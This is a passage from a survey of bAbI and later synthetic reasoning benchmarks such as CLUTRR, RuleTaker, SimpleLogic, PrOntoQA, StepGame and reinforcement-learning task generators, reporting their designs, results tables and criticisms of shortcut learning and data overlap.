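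| | "Where" answered correctly | "Where" answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no answered correctly | 209 | 4 |
| Yes/no answered wrongly | 145 | 88 |

T5 got 79% of the "where" questions right and 48% of the yes/no versions. In 145 of the 354 cases where it named the right place, it failed to confirm that the person was there. In one typical story, an irrelevant "either … or" sentence near the beginning seems to have led it to answer "maybe".

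Tamari's group take this as a sign that T5 doesn't build a single picture of the story and use it to answer every question, as people are thought to do. T5 may instead keep track of where John is but have learned a separate, worse method for answering yes/no questions, because it saw them in training only with stories about moving. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Under either one, a high score on "where" questions doesn't show that a model can use what it knows about the story.

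### New names and new wording in conversation

Facebook researchers Bordes, Boureau and Weston (2016) also made a dialogue version of bAbI, described in *Learning End-to-End Goal-Oriented Dialog*, in which a program simulates a customer booking a restaurant table. The model plays the assistant and picks each reply from about 4,200 candidates. The five tasks are asking for missing details and then querying a restaurant database, changing the query, proposing restaurants in order of rating, giving addresses and phone numbers, and holding a complete conversation. The customer's lines come from 43 sentence patterns and the assistant's from 20.

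For each task, Bordes and colleagues made a second test set with types of cuisine and locations that never occur in the training conversations. On the first task, an end-to-end memory network chose 99.9% of replies correctly with familiar names and 72.3% with new ones. On complete conversations, its accuracy fell from 96.1% to 65.5%, and the share of conversations without a mistake fell from 49.4% to zero. These drops are expected, because the network has to learn a vector for each word and has none for a cuisine absent from its training data. Adding a feature that marks a word's type in the database, such as location, raised accuracy with new names to 96.5% on the first task, but only to 77.7% on complete conversations.

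In *Challenging Neural Dialogue Models with Natural Data*, Shalyminov, Eshghi and Lemon (2017) kept the names and changed how the customer talks. Their dataset, bAbI+, takes the first restaurant task and inserts hesitations into about 40% of the customer's turns, corrections into 21% and restarts into 5%. A customer might ask for "indian food no sorry with spanish food", and the model must query the database for Spanish food even though the word "indian" also appears in the conversation. For comparison, they cite figures showing that people correct themselves in 20% of turns in ordinary British conversation and 40% in a collection of task-oriented dialogues.

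They measured how often the memory network issued exactly the right database query:

| Training dialogues | Test dialogues | Correct queries (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 original | original | 100 |
| 1,000 original | bAbI+ | 28 |
| 1,000 bAbI+ | original | 99 |
| 1,000 bAbI+ | bAbI+ | 53 |
| 100,000 bAbI+ | bAbI+ | 80.5 |

The drop from 100% to 28% is a partly unfair comparison, since the network had never had a chance to learn what "sorry" means. The 53% is more informative, because by then the network had trained on a thousand conversations full of corrections, yet it got only 72% of its own training queries right. With a hundred times as many conversations, it was still wrong about one time in five, even though the test conversations came from the same templates as the training ones. Shalyminov and colleagues suspect that the original perfect score was partly due to the "extreme homogeneity"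 of bAbI's training and test sets. A hand-built grammar that processes speech word by word got every query right on both versions, much as the hand-written programs had solved the question-answering tasks.

### Do bAbI scores predict scores on natural text?

Bordes and colleagues compared their simulated conversations with real ones and argued that the simulation was a good stand-in. They tested simple word matching, copying the reply from the most similar training conversation, a model using learned word vectors, and memory networks. These methods ranked in the same order on the simulated tasks, on conversations between people and an automatic booking system, and on chats from a commercial concierge service.

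However, these four methods differ so much that they are easy to rank, and two other results from the same experiments did not carry over to the automatic booking system's conversations. Hand-written rules scored 100% on all the simulated tasks but chose 33% of replies correctly in those conversations, against 41% for the memory network. The feature that had helped so much with new names made no difference there.

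*Do Question Answering Modeling Improvements Hold Across Benchmarks?*, by Nelson Liu, Tony Lee, Robin Jia and Percy Liang, offers a more systematic comparison. They took 20 ways of building a question-answering model, introduced between 2016 and 2020, and trained and tested each one separately on 32 benchmarks. Two benchmarks have high *concurrence* if they rank the models similarly:

`concurrence(B₁, B₂) = corr(P₁, P₂)`

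`P₁` and `P₂` are the models' scores on the first and second benchmarks. Liu's group measured the correlation between them with two standard measures. Pearson's `r` is 1 if the scores lie on a rising straight line. Kendall's `τ` is the share of model pairs that both benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Liu's group treated a `τ` above 0.8 as high, as a rough guide.

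SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, agreed well with five other tests that people wrote, with `τ` between 0.77 and 0.94. The five included one about arithmetic and one whose questions require combining facts from several passages. The bAbI tasks did not agree with SQuAD. Liu's group could convert eleven of them to SQuAD's format, in which the answer is a stretch of the text. For the seven tasks that Tamari's group later reused, `r` with SQuAD ranged from −0.40 to 0.08.

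Liu's group then wrote two synthetic tests whose rankings of models agreed with SQuAD's, so being artificial was not the cause. In FuzzySyntheticQA, a story is 150 random words, and the question is a garbled copy of the words around the answer, with some replaced by related words, some moved and some deleted. It ranked models without pretraining much as SQuAD did, but not pretrained ones. In WikidataSyntheticQA, a story is a list of facts from Wikidata, a public database, such as an astronaut's birthplace and employer. The question leaves out one element of a fact, and may use another name for a person, reverse "employer" to "employee" or replace NASA with "space agency". This test's rankings agreed with SQuAD's for both kinds of model, although its stories are not ordinary English prose.

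Tamari's group, which included Liu, repeated the comparison with their new mixtures. The two-task mixture had an `r` of 0.48 with SQuAD, and the seven-task mixture had an `r` of 0.92 and a `τ` of 0.78, close to the values for natural benchmarks. They concluded that testing new combinations makes a synthetic benchmark more useful. However, the 0.92 overstates the agreement a little, because all ten pretrained models beat all the others on both tests, and that gap alone produces a high correlation. The published scores give an `r` of about 0.75 among the pretrained models and about 0.48 among the rest.

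### What a low correlation means

bAbI can be defended on the grounds that its designers called the tasks prerequisites and never promised that they would rank models. Competent models should all get the same score on a test of necessary skills. With 9,000 training examples, 16 of the 20 models scored 100% on the task with two supporting facts, so a correlation near zero is to be expected and doesn't show that the skill is unimportant.

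This reply works less well with 900 examples. BiDAF++, an improved BiDAF, scored 100% on both two and three supporting facts, while the large version of RoBERTa scored 39% and 53%. Yet RoBERTa did better on the nearest equivalent in natural text, a benchmark that requires combining facts, where it got 65% of the answers exactly right and BiDAF++ got 54%. Some of the low bAbI scores may only reflect unsuitable training settings, since Liu's group started from the settings used for SQuAD and tried just five random alternatives. One strong pretrained model got 57% on task 1, the easiest, which looks more like a training problem than a missing skill. RoBERTa also passed both fact-chaining tasks with 9,000 examples, so its failures with 900 leave the prerequisite claim unsettled.

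Concurrence with SQuAD is also a limited measure of quality. FuzzySyntheticQA has no story, no facts and no reasoning beyond spotting similar words, yet it ranked the older models as SQuAD did. High concurrence shows that the same improvements in model design raise scores on both tests, but those improvements may have little to do with reasoning.

One of the main reasons for making bAbI was to help researchers find better methods. On the seven original tasks, however, little more than half a point separated STM from RoBERTa, while RoBERTa led by 31 points on the new combinations. Researchers who compared designs on the original tasks in those years could hardly see the much larger effect of pretraining.

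## Later synthetic benchmarks for multi-step inference

Dyna-bAbI corrected bAbI by rewriting its simulator, but most later synthetic benchmarks for multi-step inference have their own generators. Resemblance alone does not show that bAbI influenced them, because logic puzzles and tests of family relations are much older than bAbI, which dates from 2015. Better evidence of influence is what their designers reused from bAbI and what they wrote about it.

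The evidence of bAbI's influence is strongest for benchmarks that reuse its code or data, such as Dyna-bAbI, sys-bAbI and BABILong, which places bAbI stories inside very long texts. Other designers wrote new generators, but their papers discuss bAbI and explain what they did differently, which is good evidence that they were responding to it. The evidence is weakest for papers that never mention bAbI but share its design of small tasks, generated text and answers known in advance.

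*BABYREASONINGBENCH* (Dhole, 2026) presents nineteen short question-answering tasks for small language models, including the Sally-Anne test of false belief. Each task is aimed at one ability, as in bAbI, but a shared design proves little about influence on its own. Dhole took the tasks from experiments in child psychology, had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 write the questions, and does not cite bAbI.

### CLUTRR: family relations

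*CLUTRR* (Sinha, Sodhani and colleagues, 2019) generates short stories about invented families. Each story leaves out how two of its characters are related, and the model has to work it out. The main text mentions bAbI once, in a list of reading tests. Sinha's group say they were inspired by inductive logic programming, in which programs work out general rules from examples, and by CLEVR, a synthetic test with questions about pictures. They did respond to Kaushik and Lipton, who had found the leaks in bAbI's questions. To avoid such leaks, CLUTRR gives the model only the two names instead of a written question.

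The generator builds a random family tree and picks two people, whose relation becomes the answer. It then works backwards through a fixed set of sixteen rules to find a chain of facts that implies this answer. The number of facts in the chain is the difficulty setting. Finally, it turns the facts into a story using 6,016 paraphrases that online workers wrote for chains of one to three facts, which the program joins together for longer chains. Here is one such chain, from a sample story:

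| Sentence | Fact | What follows for Brett |
|---|---|---|
| Frank went to the park with his father, Brett. | Frank is Brett's son | |
| Frank called his brother Boyd. | Boyd is Frank's brother | Boyd is Brett's son |
| Boyd went to a baseball game with his son Jim. | Jim is Boyd's son | Jim is Brett's grandson |

Joining three facts takes two reasoning steps, and the order matters. A reader who starts from the other end learns that Jim is Frank's nephew but can go no further, because none of the sixteen rules covers a son's nephew, who might be related to Brett only by marriage. The story doesn't state the rules, so the model has to learn from examples, as in most bAbI tasks, that a son's brother is a son and that a son's son is a grandson.

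Sinha and colleagues kept some things out of the training data. A fifth of the paraphrases appeared only in test stories, and so did a tenth of the possible chains with more than two facts. They also trained models on chains of two and three facts, or two to four, and tested them on chains of up to ten. Before that, they gave some of the puzzles to people:

| Facts in the chain | People working quickly (% correct) | People with unlimited time (% correct) |
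|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85 | 100 |
| 3 | 77 | 100 |
| 4 | 48 | 100 |
| 5 | 42 | 100 |
| 6 | 41 | 100 |

The quick group took 83 seconds per puzzle on average, and the patient group took six minutes with pen and paper.

The models that read the text did worse than a graph network that received the family facts directly as a diagram of people and relations. When trained and tested on chains of two and three facts, the graph network scored 100% and the best text model, an LSTM on top of BERT, scored 67%. Every model got steadily worse as the chains grew towards ten facts. Adding four-fact chains to the training data helped all the models, and the graph network improved most.

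CLUTRR also controls the kind of distractor. A distractor can add a second, longer chain of facts linking the two people, describe other relatives of one of them, or describe people with no link to either. The table shows percent accuracy on chains of two and three facts.

| Distractors in training | Distractors in test | LSTM | BERT with LSTM | Graph network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | 58 | 67 | 100 |
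| none | second route | 76 | 66 | 24 |
| none | other relatives | 70 | 55 | 51 |
| none | unrelated people | 49 | 50 | 80 |
| second route | second route | 67 | 57 | 98 |
| other relatives | other relatives | 51 | 53 | 93 |
| unrelated people | unrelated people | 57 | 47 | 96 |

Oddly, the LSTM did better on two kinds of distractor it had never seen than on clean stories. Sinha's group suspect that the extra sentences revealed useful information, such as a character's gender. If so, the LSTM was using a clue unrelated to the chain. The graph network did badly on unfamiliar distractors but could handle each kind after training on it.

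In an experiment in the paper's appendix, Sinha and colleagues replaced the workers' paraphrases with simple sentences in the style of bAbI and repeated twelve of the distractor tests. The LSTM's average rose from 47% to 83%, slightly above the graph network's 82%, and the BERT model's rose from 43% to 60%. Since the chains of inference were just as long as before, much of CLUTRR's difficulty for these models came from unfamiliar wording, which bAbI's designers had deliberately kept out of their tasks.

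CLUTRR fixes several of bAbI's weaknesses. Designers can adjust the number of facts and choose the type of distractor, and the test includes longer chains than the training data. CLUTRR also mixes several relations in one chain, which Lee's group had found in only two of the bAbI tasks. But like bAbI, it has a small closed world and a few doubtful answers. There are only 22 possible answers, and two of the sixteen rules treat a child's grandparent as one's own parent and a child's uncle as one's own brother, though both could be in-laws. The patient human solvers still agreed with the answer key every time, so these cases seem to have caused little trouble.

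### RuleTaker: rules stated in the text

Clark, Tafjord and Richardson (2020), in *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language*, describe bAbI's task 15 as a first step towards their own work, because it includes a general rule (sheep are afraid of wolves) and requires the model to apply it to a sheep named Gertrude. They point out that the rules in the other tasks are implicit. No task 1 story includes the rule that a person who goes to the hallway is then in the hallway, so a model has to learn it in training.

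The RuleTaker benchmark puts the rules in the story and changes them from story to story. In one story, Bob is big, big people are rough and all rough people are green. The model has to label "Bob is green" as true or false. The proof uses two rules, so the question has a proof depth of two. A statement counts as false unless it follows from the facts and rules.

The program makes a question by choosing up to 16 random facts and 9 random rules, deriving everything that follows from them, and recording how many rules each conclusion needs. It then writes the whole set using templates. Clark and colleagues made five datasets with different maximum depths and trained a separate copy of RoBERTa on each. The table gives accuracy in percent on one shared test set.

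| Proof depth of test question | Trained to depth 0 | Trained to depth 1 | Trained to depth 2 | Trained to depth 3 | Trained to depth 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 57.9 | 99.0 | 98.8 | 98.5 | 98.4 |
| 2 | 34.3 | 36.8 | 98.8 | 98.8 | 98.4 |
| 3 | 20.4 | 23.1 | 71.1 | 98.5 | 98.8 |
| 4 | 10.2 | 11.4 | 43.4 | 98.8 | 99.2 |
| 5 | 11.2 | 12.3 | 37.2 | 97.6 | 99.8 |

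The model trained on questions up to depth three answered questions at depths four and five almost perfectly. No bAbI experiment could have shown this, because each bAbI task has its own fairly fixed number of facts. Training to depth two was not enough. The shallow models that scored near 10% did far worse than guessing because they had learned to answer "false" to anything the story didn't state outright, and most of the deep questions are about true conclusions.

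Clark's group also deleted sentences one at a time to see which ones the model relied on. When they removed a sentence that the proof needed, the answer should have changed from true to false, and it did in 81% of about 20,500 cases. When they removed an irrelevant sentence, the answer stayed the same more than 99% of the time. So the model was mostly using the right sentences, but in about one in five cases where a needed sentence was removed, it kept an answer that no longer followed.

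Results were mixed on problems from outside the generator. The model trained to depth five scored between 97% and 100% on a classic puzzle about which birds can fly. It scored 76.7% on the largest of four problems about electrical circuits, while the model trained only to depth one scored 97.5%. Clark and colleagues traced most of the errors to a kind of false statement that was very rare in their training data. When crowd workers rephrased the facts and rules, a method borrowed from CLUTRR, the depth-five model scored 66.6% overall and 25.4% at depth four. Training on some of the rephrased stories raised a model's overall score to 98.8%.

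Clark's group also ran an experiment similar to the scrambled version of bAbI, on which Weston's group had expected a good learner to score about as well as on English. They consistently replaced each word with a random one and retrained RoBERTa, and its accuracy dropped from 99.3% to 83.3%. By the bAbI designers' standard this is a failure, since the logic was unchanged. The drop also shows how much of the original result depended on what RoBERTa had already learned about English.

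RuleTaker varies its rules, which are fixed in bAbI, and adds questions that need longer chains of inference than those in the training data. Most sentences in its stories are distractors. Like bAbI, it uses template sentences and a tiny vocabulary, and one generator produces both the training and the test questions. Random facts and rules may also produce few hard problems. *Pushing the Limits of Rule Reasoning in Transformers through Natural Language Satisfiability* (2021) shows that RuleTaker's language can express any 3SAT problem, a famously hard type that requires finding true and false values that satisfy many short conditions at once. It then builds difficult stories from random 3SAT problems.

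### Learning statistics instead of rules

Clark and colleagues left open whether their models were "actually" reasoning. In *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) concluded that a model with near-perfect scores on this kind of test had not learned to reason. Their benchmark, SimpleLogic, resembles RuleTaker. It has facts such as "Alice is happy", rules that combine up to three conditions, and questions that need up to six steps. The paper cites RuleTaker and CLUTRR but not bAbI.

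They first showed that BERT can solve the problems. They set its weights by hand, much as Lee's group had done for bAbI, so that the first layer reads the text and each later layer applies the rules once. This version answered every question with up to ten steps correctly, so any failure of a trained BERT on these questions is a failure of learning.

Zhang's group then generated questions in two ways. The "rules-first" method draws random facts and rules and works out the answers. The "answers-first" method decides at random which statements are true and then draws facts and rules that fit. Both methods can produce any problem in SimpleLogic, and the correct way to solve a problem is the same whichever method produced it. The table gives BERT's accuracy in percent by number of steps.

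| Trained on | Tested on | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| rules-first | rules-first | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.7 | 99.3 | 98.3 | 97.5 | 95.5 |
| rules-first | answers-first | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.3 | 96.0 | 90.4 | 75.0 | 57.3 |
| answers-first | answers-first | 100 | 100 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| answers-first | rules-first | 97.3 | 66.9 | 53.0 | 54.2 | 59.5 | 65.6 | 69.2 |

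Training on both kinds of question at once restored near-perfect scores on both. But accuracy at six steps fell to 55.2% when Zhang's group slightly changed the answers-first method so that conclusions tended to have more alternative proofs.

They explain that adding a rule can never make a provable statement unprovable, so a statement is more likely to be true in a problem with more rules. In the rules-first data, about half the statements are true in problems with 38 rules, compared with 92.7% in problems with 80. A model can therefore do well on problems with many rules just by answering "true".

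They removed this clue by discarding questions until true and false were equally common for each number of rules up to 80. Accuracy on the six-step answers-first questions rose from 57.3% to 68.1%. The remedy is expensive, however. If a fraction `p` of the questions with some feature are true, and `p` is more than half, balancing them keeps all the false ones and an equal number of true ones. So the generator has to produce

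`k = 1 / (2(1 − p))`

times as many questions as it keeps. The cost climbs quickly when several clues combine:

| Known about the problem | Share of true answers (%) | Questions needed per question kept |
|---|---|---|
| 15 facts | 90.8 | 5.5 |
| 15 facts, and average rule length between 2.65 and 2.75 | 97.5 | 20.0 |
| the same, and 58 rules | 99.1 | 55.6 |

There may be any number of such clues, many too complicated for a person to spot, so Zhang and colleagues think it infeasible to remove them all. This goes further than Kaushik and Lipton's criticism of bAbI. Randomizing motives and sizes would remove the clues they found, but the number of rules predicts the answer in any generator not carefully designed to prevent it. This problem also weakens RuleTaker's evidence, because its deeper test questions came from the same generator as its training questions.

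The claim by Zhang's group that a model "has not learned to reason" is still too strong for part of the data. The rules-first model scored 96% on three-step questions from the other method and 90.4% on four-step questions, so some of what it learned carried over. The answers-first model fits the claim better, since it could barely do a single step on questions from the other method.

In *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*, Saparov and He (2022) thought it unclear whether Zhang's result would hold for large language models, which can write out intermediate steps before answering (chain of thought). Zhang's BERT had to answer at once. A large model given eight worked examples in its prompt also has little chance to learn the statistics of a question generator, unlike a BERT trained on hundreds of thousands of the generator's questions.

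### PrOntoQA: invented categories and checked steps

A large language model has a different possible shortcut, because it may have learned the answer in training. Saparov and He make this criticism of bAbI, grouping it with tests whose content agrees with the real world, where a model might recall the answer without reasoning. The criticism fits some tasks well. A model trained on text about wolves can guess what sheep are afraid of, and one trained on text about footballs and suitcases can guess which fits inside which. But it doesn't fit the location tasks, because a model can't learn from its training data which room Mary is in.

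In the PrOntoQA benchmark, a story describes a chain of categories. For example, every cat is a carnivore, no carnivore is herbivorous, carnivores are mammals, and Fae is a cat. The question is whether "Fae is not herbivorous" is true. The generator can produce three versions of such a story. One uses true categories like these, another uses real words in false combinations, such as "all mammals are cats", and the third uses invented words such as "wumpus", so knowledge of animals does not help. Designers can also set the number of steps, change the order of the sentences, and add distractors that keep simple guesses from working.

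The sentences are so regular that a program can translate them back into logic. This let Saparov and He check each step that a model wrote. Suppose the model has correctly established that Fae is a carnivore:

| The model's next step | Verdict |
|---|---|
| No carnivore is herbivorous, so Fae is not herbivorous. | valid and useful |
| Every carnivore is a mammal, so Fae is a mammal. | valid but leads away from the answer |
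| Every carnivore is a cat, so Fae is a cat. | invalid |

They tested several versions of GPT-3 in September 2022, with 400 questions for each combination of settings. Only the largest version that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions did better than chance. It handled one and three steps well, but at five steps its accuracy dropped to chance if the story's sentences were in the opposite order to the proof. It did much better with true categories, where going from three to five steps did not lower its accuracy, apparently because it used prior information about animals to skip steps. False and invented categories gave similar, lower scores.

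Most individual steps were valid, including 93.2% of those in the five-step questions with invented categories, even under a strict standard. When a proof went wrong, the first mistake was most often a valid step that did not help reach the conclusion, and the model often failed to return to a useful line of reasoning. Saparov and He concluded that the model could deduce but had trouble planning. Scoring only the final answers could not have separated these two abilities. Still, across the 48 experiments, final-answer accuracy agreed well with the share of correct proofs when skipped steps counted as correct.

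PrOntoQA avoids bAbI's dependence on familiar facts by using unfamiliar words, and it also tests how a model reached an answer. The number of steps is adjustable, and the chains in the 2022 experiments are longer than those in bAbI's task 15. The deduction is still very narrow, because every step in those experiments applies the same rule as task 15, as in "Fae is a cat, and cats are carnivores, so Fae is a carnivore".

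### Scores in 2025 and 2026

Some newer models overcame the failures of 2022. In *Large Language Models Imitate Logical Reasoning, but at what Cost?*, McGinness and Baumgartner (2025) tested leading models from December 2023, September 2024 and June 2025 on PrOntoQA. They used false categories with distractors, which they considered the hardest setting, and asked 100 questions at each length of one, two and three steps. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, both from the 2025 group, were nearly perfect.

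McGinness and Baumgartner attribute most of the improvement between 2023 and 2024 to models writing out their steps without being told to. The 2023 models usually replied with a bare "True" or "False", and their accuracy rose when the prompt asked for reasoning. They credit the later gain to models that companies had explicitly trained to think before answering. They also checked whether the models had seen the questions before, and found signs of this only in Falcon3 10B, a small model. The study is limited by its use of three-step problems, since GPT-3 had already done well at three steps and failed at five.

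They reached a similar score with less computation by having three small models translate each story into logic and a standard solver, Z3, work out the answer. Yang's group had divided the work the same way on bAbI. Together, the small models and Z3 were nearly perfect and used about a fifth of the computation of DeepSeek R1, a large reasoning model.

CLUTRR no longer separates models very well either. *PBEBench* (2025) tested openly available models on CLUTRR's family puzzles without first training them on the task. Models built for long reasoning generally did better, but the gap was small. Two models from OpenAI's gpt-oss family did best at medium reasoning effort. At the highest setting, they more often produced no answer because they reached the token limit while still reasoning.

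Designers have responded mainly by making the deductions longer. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026) tests models as recent as Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 on problems written in Prolog, a logic programming language.

### Task generators as training environments

Generators are also used to train reasoning models through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A model attempts a problem several times, a program checks each attempt, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. This requires a large supply of problems whose answers a program can check, which generators provide.

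*REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) presents a library of more than 100 generators for algebra, logic, graphs, games and other subjects. Each has settings for difficulty and a program that marks the answers, much as Weston's group had described for bAbI a decade earlier. Stojanovski's group compare their library with generated games and puzzles but do not mention bAbI when they discuss earlier work. They say that most earlier reasoning datasets were fixed, which was true of bAbI in practice, as Tamari and colleagues had complained.

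On the hard settings, models trained to reason outperformed general models. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 63.5% and DeepSeek R1 59.5%, while the best general model, Llama 4 Maverick, scored 41.5%. Raising the difficulty lowered o3-mini's score by 71.9 points on code tasks and 33.8 on graph tasks, drops that a benchmark with fixed difficulty could not have measured.

The training experiments tested whether practice on one subject helps with another. They used Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, and the table gives its accuracy in percent.

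| Practice | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| algorithms | algebra | 23.8 | 52.9 |
| algorithms | geometry | 0.8 | 23.2 |
| logic | tasks on graphs | 19.8 | 28.9 |
| algebra | ARC (visual patterns written as text) | 6.5 | 4.2 |
| generated maths | MATH (competition problems) | 48.5 | 58.2 |
| generated maths | GSM8K (school word problems) | 76.2 | 76.7 |

The gain on MATH is the most interesting result because people wrote those problems, while the model had trained only on generated ones. A second small model, Llama 3.2 3B, improved by only 1.1 points on MATH.

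*RLVE* (2025) describes 400 training environments built on problems that a short program can solve, such as sorting a list. It justifies them much as Weston's group justified bAbI in 2015, on the grounds that solving such problems may teach a model habits that help elsewhere, such as breaking up a problem and checking its own work. Critics of bAbI had found it odd to train a model on tasks that a short program could solve. For bAbI the wider benefit was mostly a hope, and the transfer results are some evidence for it.

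In *RESYN*, He, Weir and colleagues (2026) had a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, write the generators too. They started from about 100 keywords, such as "path finding" and "sorting", asked for eight environments per keyword, and kept the 418 that passed their quality checks. One of them produces a grid of numbers and asks for the cheapest route from the top left to the bottom right, moving only right or down:

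| | | | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 8 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 | 2 | 9 |
| 1 | 4 | 7 | 2 |

Always stepping to the neighbour with the smaller number gives 2 + 5 + 1 + 6 + 2 + 7 + 2 = 25. Going down the left side and then along the bottom gives 2 + 5 + 3 + 1 + 4 + 7 + 2 = 24, the minimum. The solver has to compare whole routes, whereas bAbI's path-finding task requires only a route that connects two rooms. He and colleagues do not cite bAbI either. They took most of their keywords from two collections of reasoning tasks, BIG-Bench Hard and KOR-Bench. *SAT-RL* (2026), which trains language models with the help of logic solvers, does cite CLUTRR, one of the benchmarks above.

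He's group trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 16,000 generated problems. Its score rose from 82.3% to 91.4% on GSM8K and from 65.9% to 75.2% on BIG-Bench Hard. With the number of problems held constant, training on 400 environments gave 75.2% on BIG-Bench Hard, 100 gave 69.9% and 25 gave 71.2%. The most varied training set worked best, as Tamari's group had found with their varied stories, although 25 environments did slightly better than 100.

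The BIG-Bench Hard result is less independent than the GSM8K result because some of the keywords came from BIG-Bench Hard itself. He's group argue that one or two words can hardly leak a test question, but the keywords may still have steered the model's practice towards the same kinds of task. On a harder successor, BIG-Bench Extra Hard, the trained model scored 14.3%, up from 11.2%. Always giving the most common answer to each task scores 13.1%.

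## Later synthetic benchmarks for spatial inference

Most early models failed bAbI's tasks 17 (positional reasoning) and 19 (path finding), perhaps because the questions mix several relations. By 2020, STM solved both almost perfectly. Shi, Zhang and Lipani (2022) argued in *StepGame* that such scores came from faults in the two tasks, not from an ability to infer positions. They introduced a harder benchmark, also called StepGame, which other groups have since used, corrected and criticised.

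### What tasks 17 and 19 leave out

Shi and colleagues found that 23.2% of the test examples for bAbI task 17 also occur in its training data. For task 19, they compared only the question and the sentences needed to answer it, and found that 80.2% of these combinations in the test set also occur in training. A model still has to pick the right sentences out of the story, but once it has, it has usually seen them with the same question in training.

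They also complained that the tasks vary little. The stories use four directions and no diagonals, a few fixed names and a narrow range of sentences, and no question needs more than two statements. They said the tasks don't test whether a model can cope with irrelevant or redundant statements, either. This is true of task 17, whose stories have only two sentences, but not of task 19. In the path-finding story that Lee's programs solved, the route from the garden to the bedroom depends on only two of the five statements.

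Mirzaee, Rajaby Faghihi and colleagues had made similar objections to task 17 a year earlier in *SpartQA* (2021). They addressed these problems by describing richer scenes, while Shi's group kept the scenes simple and made the chains of relations longer.

### StepGame: adding steps on a grid

A StepGame story describes the positions of objects, named by letters, on a grid. Each sentence relates two objects by one of eight relations: above, below, left, right and the four diagonals. To write a story, a program picks `k + 1` letters, links them in a chain with `k` random relations, and chooses two to ask about. It then turns each relation into a sentence and shuffles the sentences. The answer is one of the eight relations or "overlap", since a chain can lead back to an occupied point. A random guess among these nine answers is right about 11% of the time.

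The wording came from crowd workers, who looked at a picture of two objects and described their relative positions. In each new round, they saw the good descriptions collected so far and had to write different ones, until nobody could think of any more. Some descriptions use compass points or clock faces, as in "J is at O's 6 o'clock".

Even without the varied wording, the number of possible examples is

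`(k + 1)! · C(26, k + 1) · 16ᵏ · (k!/2) · 2 · C(k + 1, 2)`

`C(n, m)` is the number of ways to choose `m` things from `n`. The program chooses and orders `k + 1` of the 26 letters, and each link can be any of eight relations, each worded in one of two ways ("A is left of B" or "B is right of A"). The rest of the formula counts the orders of the sentences and the possible questions. The formula gives 10,400 examples for one relation and more than 23 million for two. Shi's group found overlap between training and test examples only in stories with one relation.

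Li, Hogg and Cohn (2024) used the following story in *Advancing Spatial Reasoning in Large Language Models* to show language models how to solve such problems. The question is where W is relative to E.

| Sentence (condensed) | As a step on the grid |
|---|---|
| Q is to the right of O, on the same level. | `Q = O + (1, 0)` |
| Q is at the top left and M at the bottom right. | `M = Q + (1, −1)` |
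| X is directly above E. | `X = E + (0, 1)` |
| O is at the upper right of E. | `O = E + (1, 1)` |
| W is to the right of M and below it. | `W = M + (1, −1)` |

Starting from E, the solver reaches O, then Q, then M, then W, and adds the steps:

`W − E = (1, 1) + (1, 0) + (1, −1) + (1, −1) = (4, −1)`

The first number is positive and the second negative, so W is to the lower right of E. The sentence about X is a distractor.

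The sum works only if every relation means exactly one step on the grid, but the story doesn't state this rule. In ordinary English, "O is at the upper right of E" doesn't specify the distance. W is certainly to the right of E, because every link on the route goes right. But the route goes up once and down twice, so if O is far enough above E, W could be above E as well. A network that trains on thousands of these stories can learn the convention from the answers, while someone who reads a single story has to guess it.

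The number of relations, `k`, sets the difficulty, and Shi's group count one reasoning step for each. *QSTRBench* (2026), a newer test of spatial and temporal reasoning, notes that a story with ten relations needs only up to ten steps. The average is much lower. If the program picks the two letters at random from the chain, they are on average

`(k + 2) / 3`

links apart, which is four links when `k` is ten. Only one ten-relation question in 55 spans the whole chain, and ten in 55 ask about two letters that a single sentence connects.

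### How the best bAbI models did

StepGame has three kinds of distractor, none of which changes the correct answer. Irrelevant distractors add a side branch with new letters to the chain. Disconnected distractors add a separate chain with no link to the first. Supporting distractors add relations that may offer a second route between the letters in the question.

Shi's group trained each model on stories with one to five relations and no distractors, then tested it on stories with distractors and one to ten relations. The table gives accuracy in percent. TP-MANN is the group's own model.

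| Model | bAbI 17 | bAbI 19 | 1 relation | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relation network | 97 | 99 | 23 | 17 | 15 | 12 | 11 |
| Recurrent relational network | 98 | 50 | 24 | 20 | 16 | 12 | 12 |
| Universal transformer | 99 | 94 | 45 | 28 | 17 | 13 | 12 |
| STM | 98 | 100 | 53 | 36 | 23 | 15 | 12 |
| TPR-RNN | 98 | 100 | 70 | 46 | 36 | 25 | 13 |
| TP-MANN | 100 | 100 | 86 | 60 | 50 | 31 | 21 |

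With ten relations, every model except TP-MANN scored close to chance. TP-MANN stores facts as triples, much like TPR-RNN, but after reading the whole story it goes over its memory several times to combine stored facts. The extra passes helped most on longer chains. The comparison favours TP-MANN somewhat, because its inventors designed it with StepGame in mind and took the other models' settings from those models' original papers.

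Unfamiliar distractors and varied wording caused many of the errors in this table. Questions about a story with one relation don't require combining relations, yet the relation network answered only 23% of them correctly and STM 53%. *Transfer Learning with Synthetic Corpora for Spatial Role Labeling and Reasoning* (Mirzaee and Kordjamshidi, 2022) tested BERT, a pretrained model, on the same problem. BERT scored 98% with one relation, 95% with two and 92% with three, but only 72% with four, 58% with five and 34% with ten. Pretraining had mostly removed the difficulty of reading the stories, but BERT still did poorly on long chains of relations.

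### Scenes that leave some questions open

SpartQA starts from NLVR, an existing collection of pictures that each show three blocks holding coloured shapes. Two students described some of the shapes in their own words and wrote four types of question, which asked for the relation between two objects, the block containing a certain object, which of two objects fits a description, or a yes/no answer. Each description and its 8 to 16 questions took them about an hour. They wrote about 1,100 questions in total, and experts answered 92% of a sample correctly.

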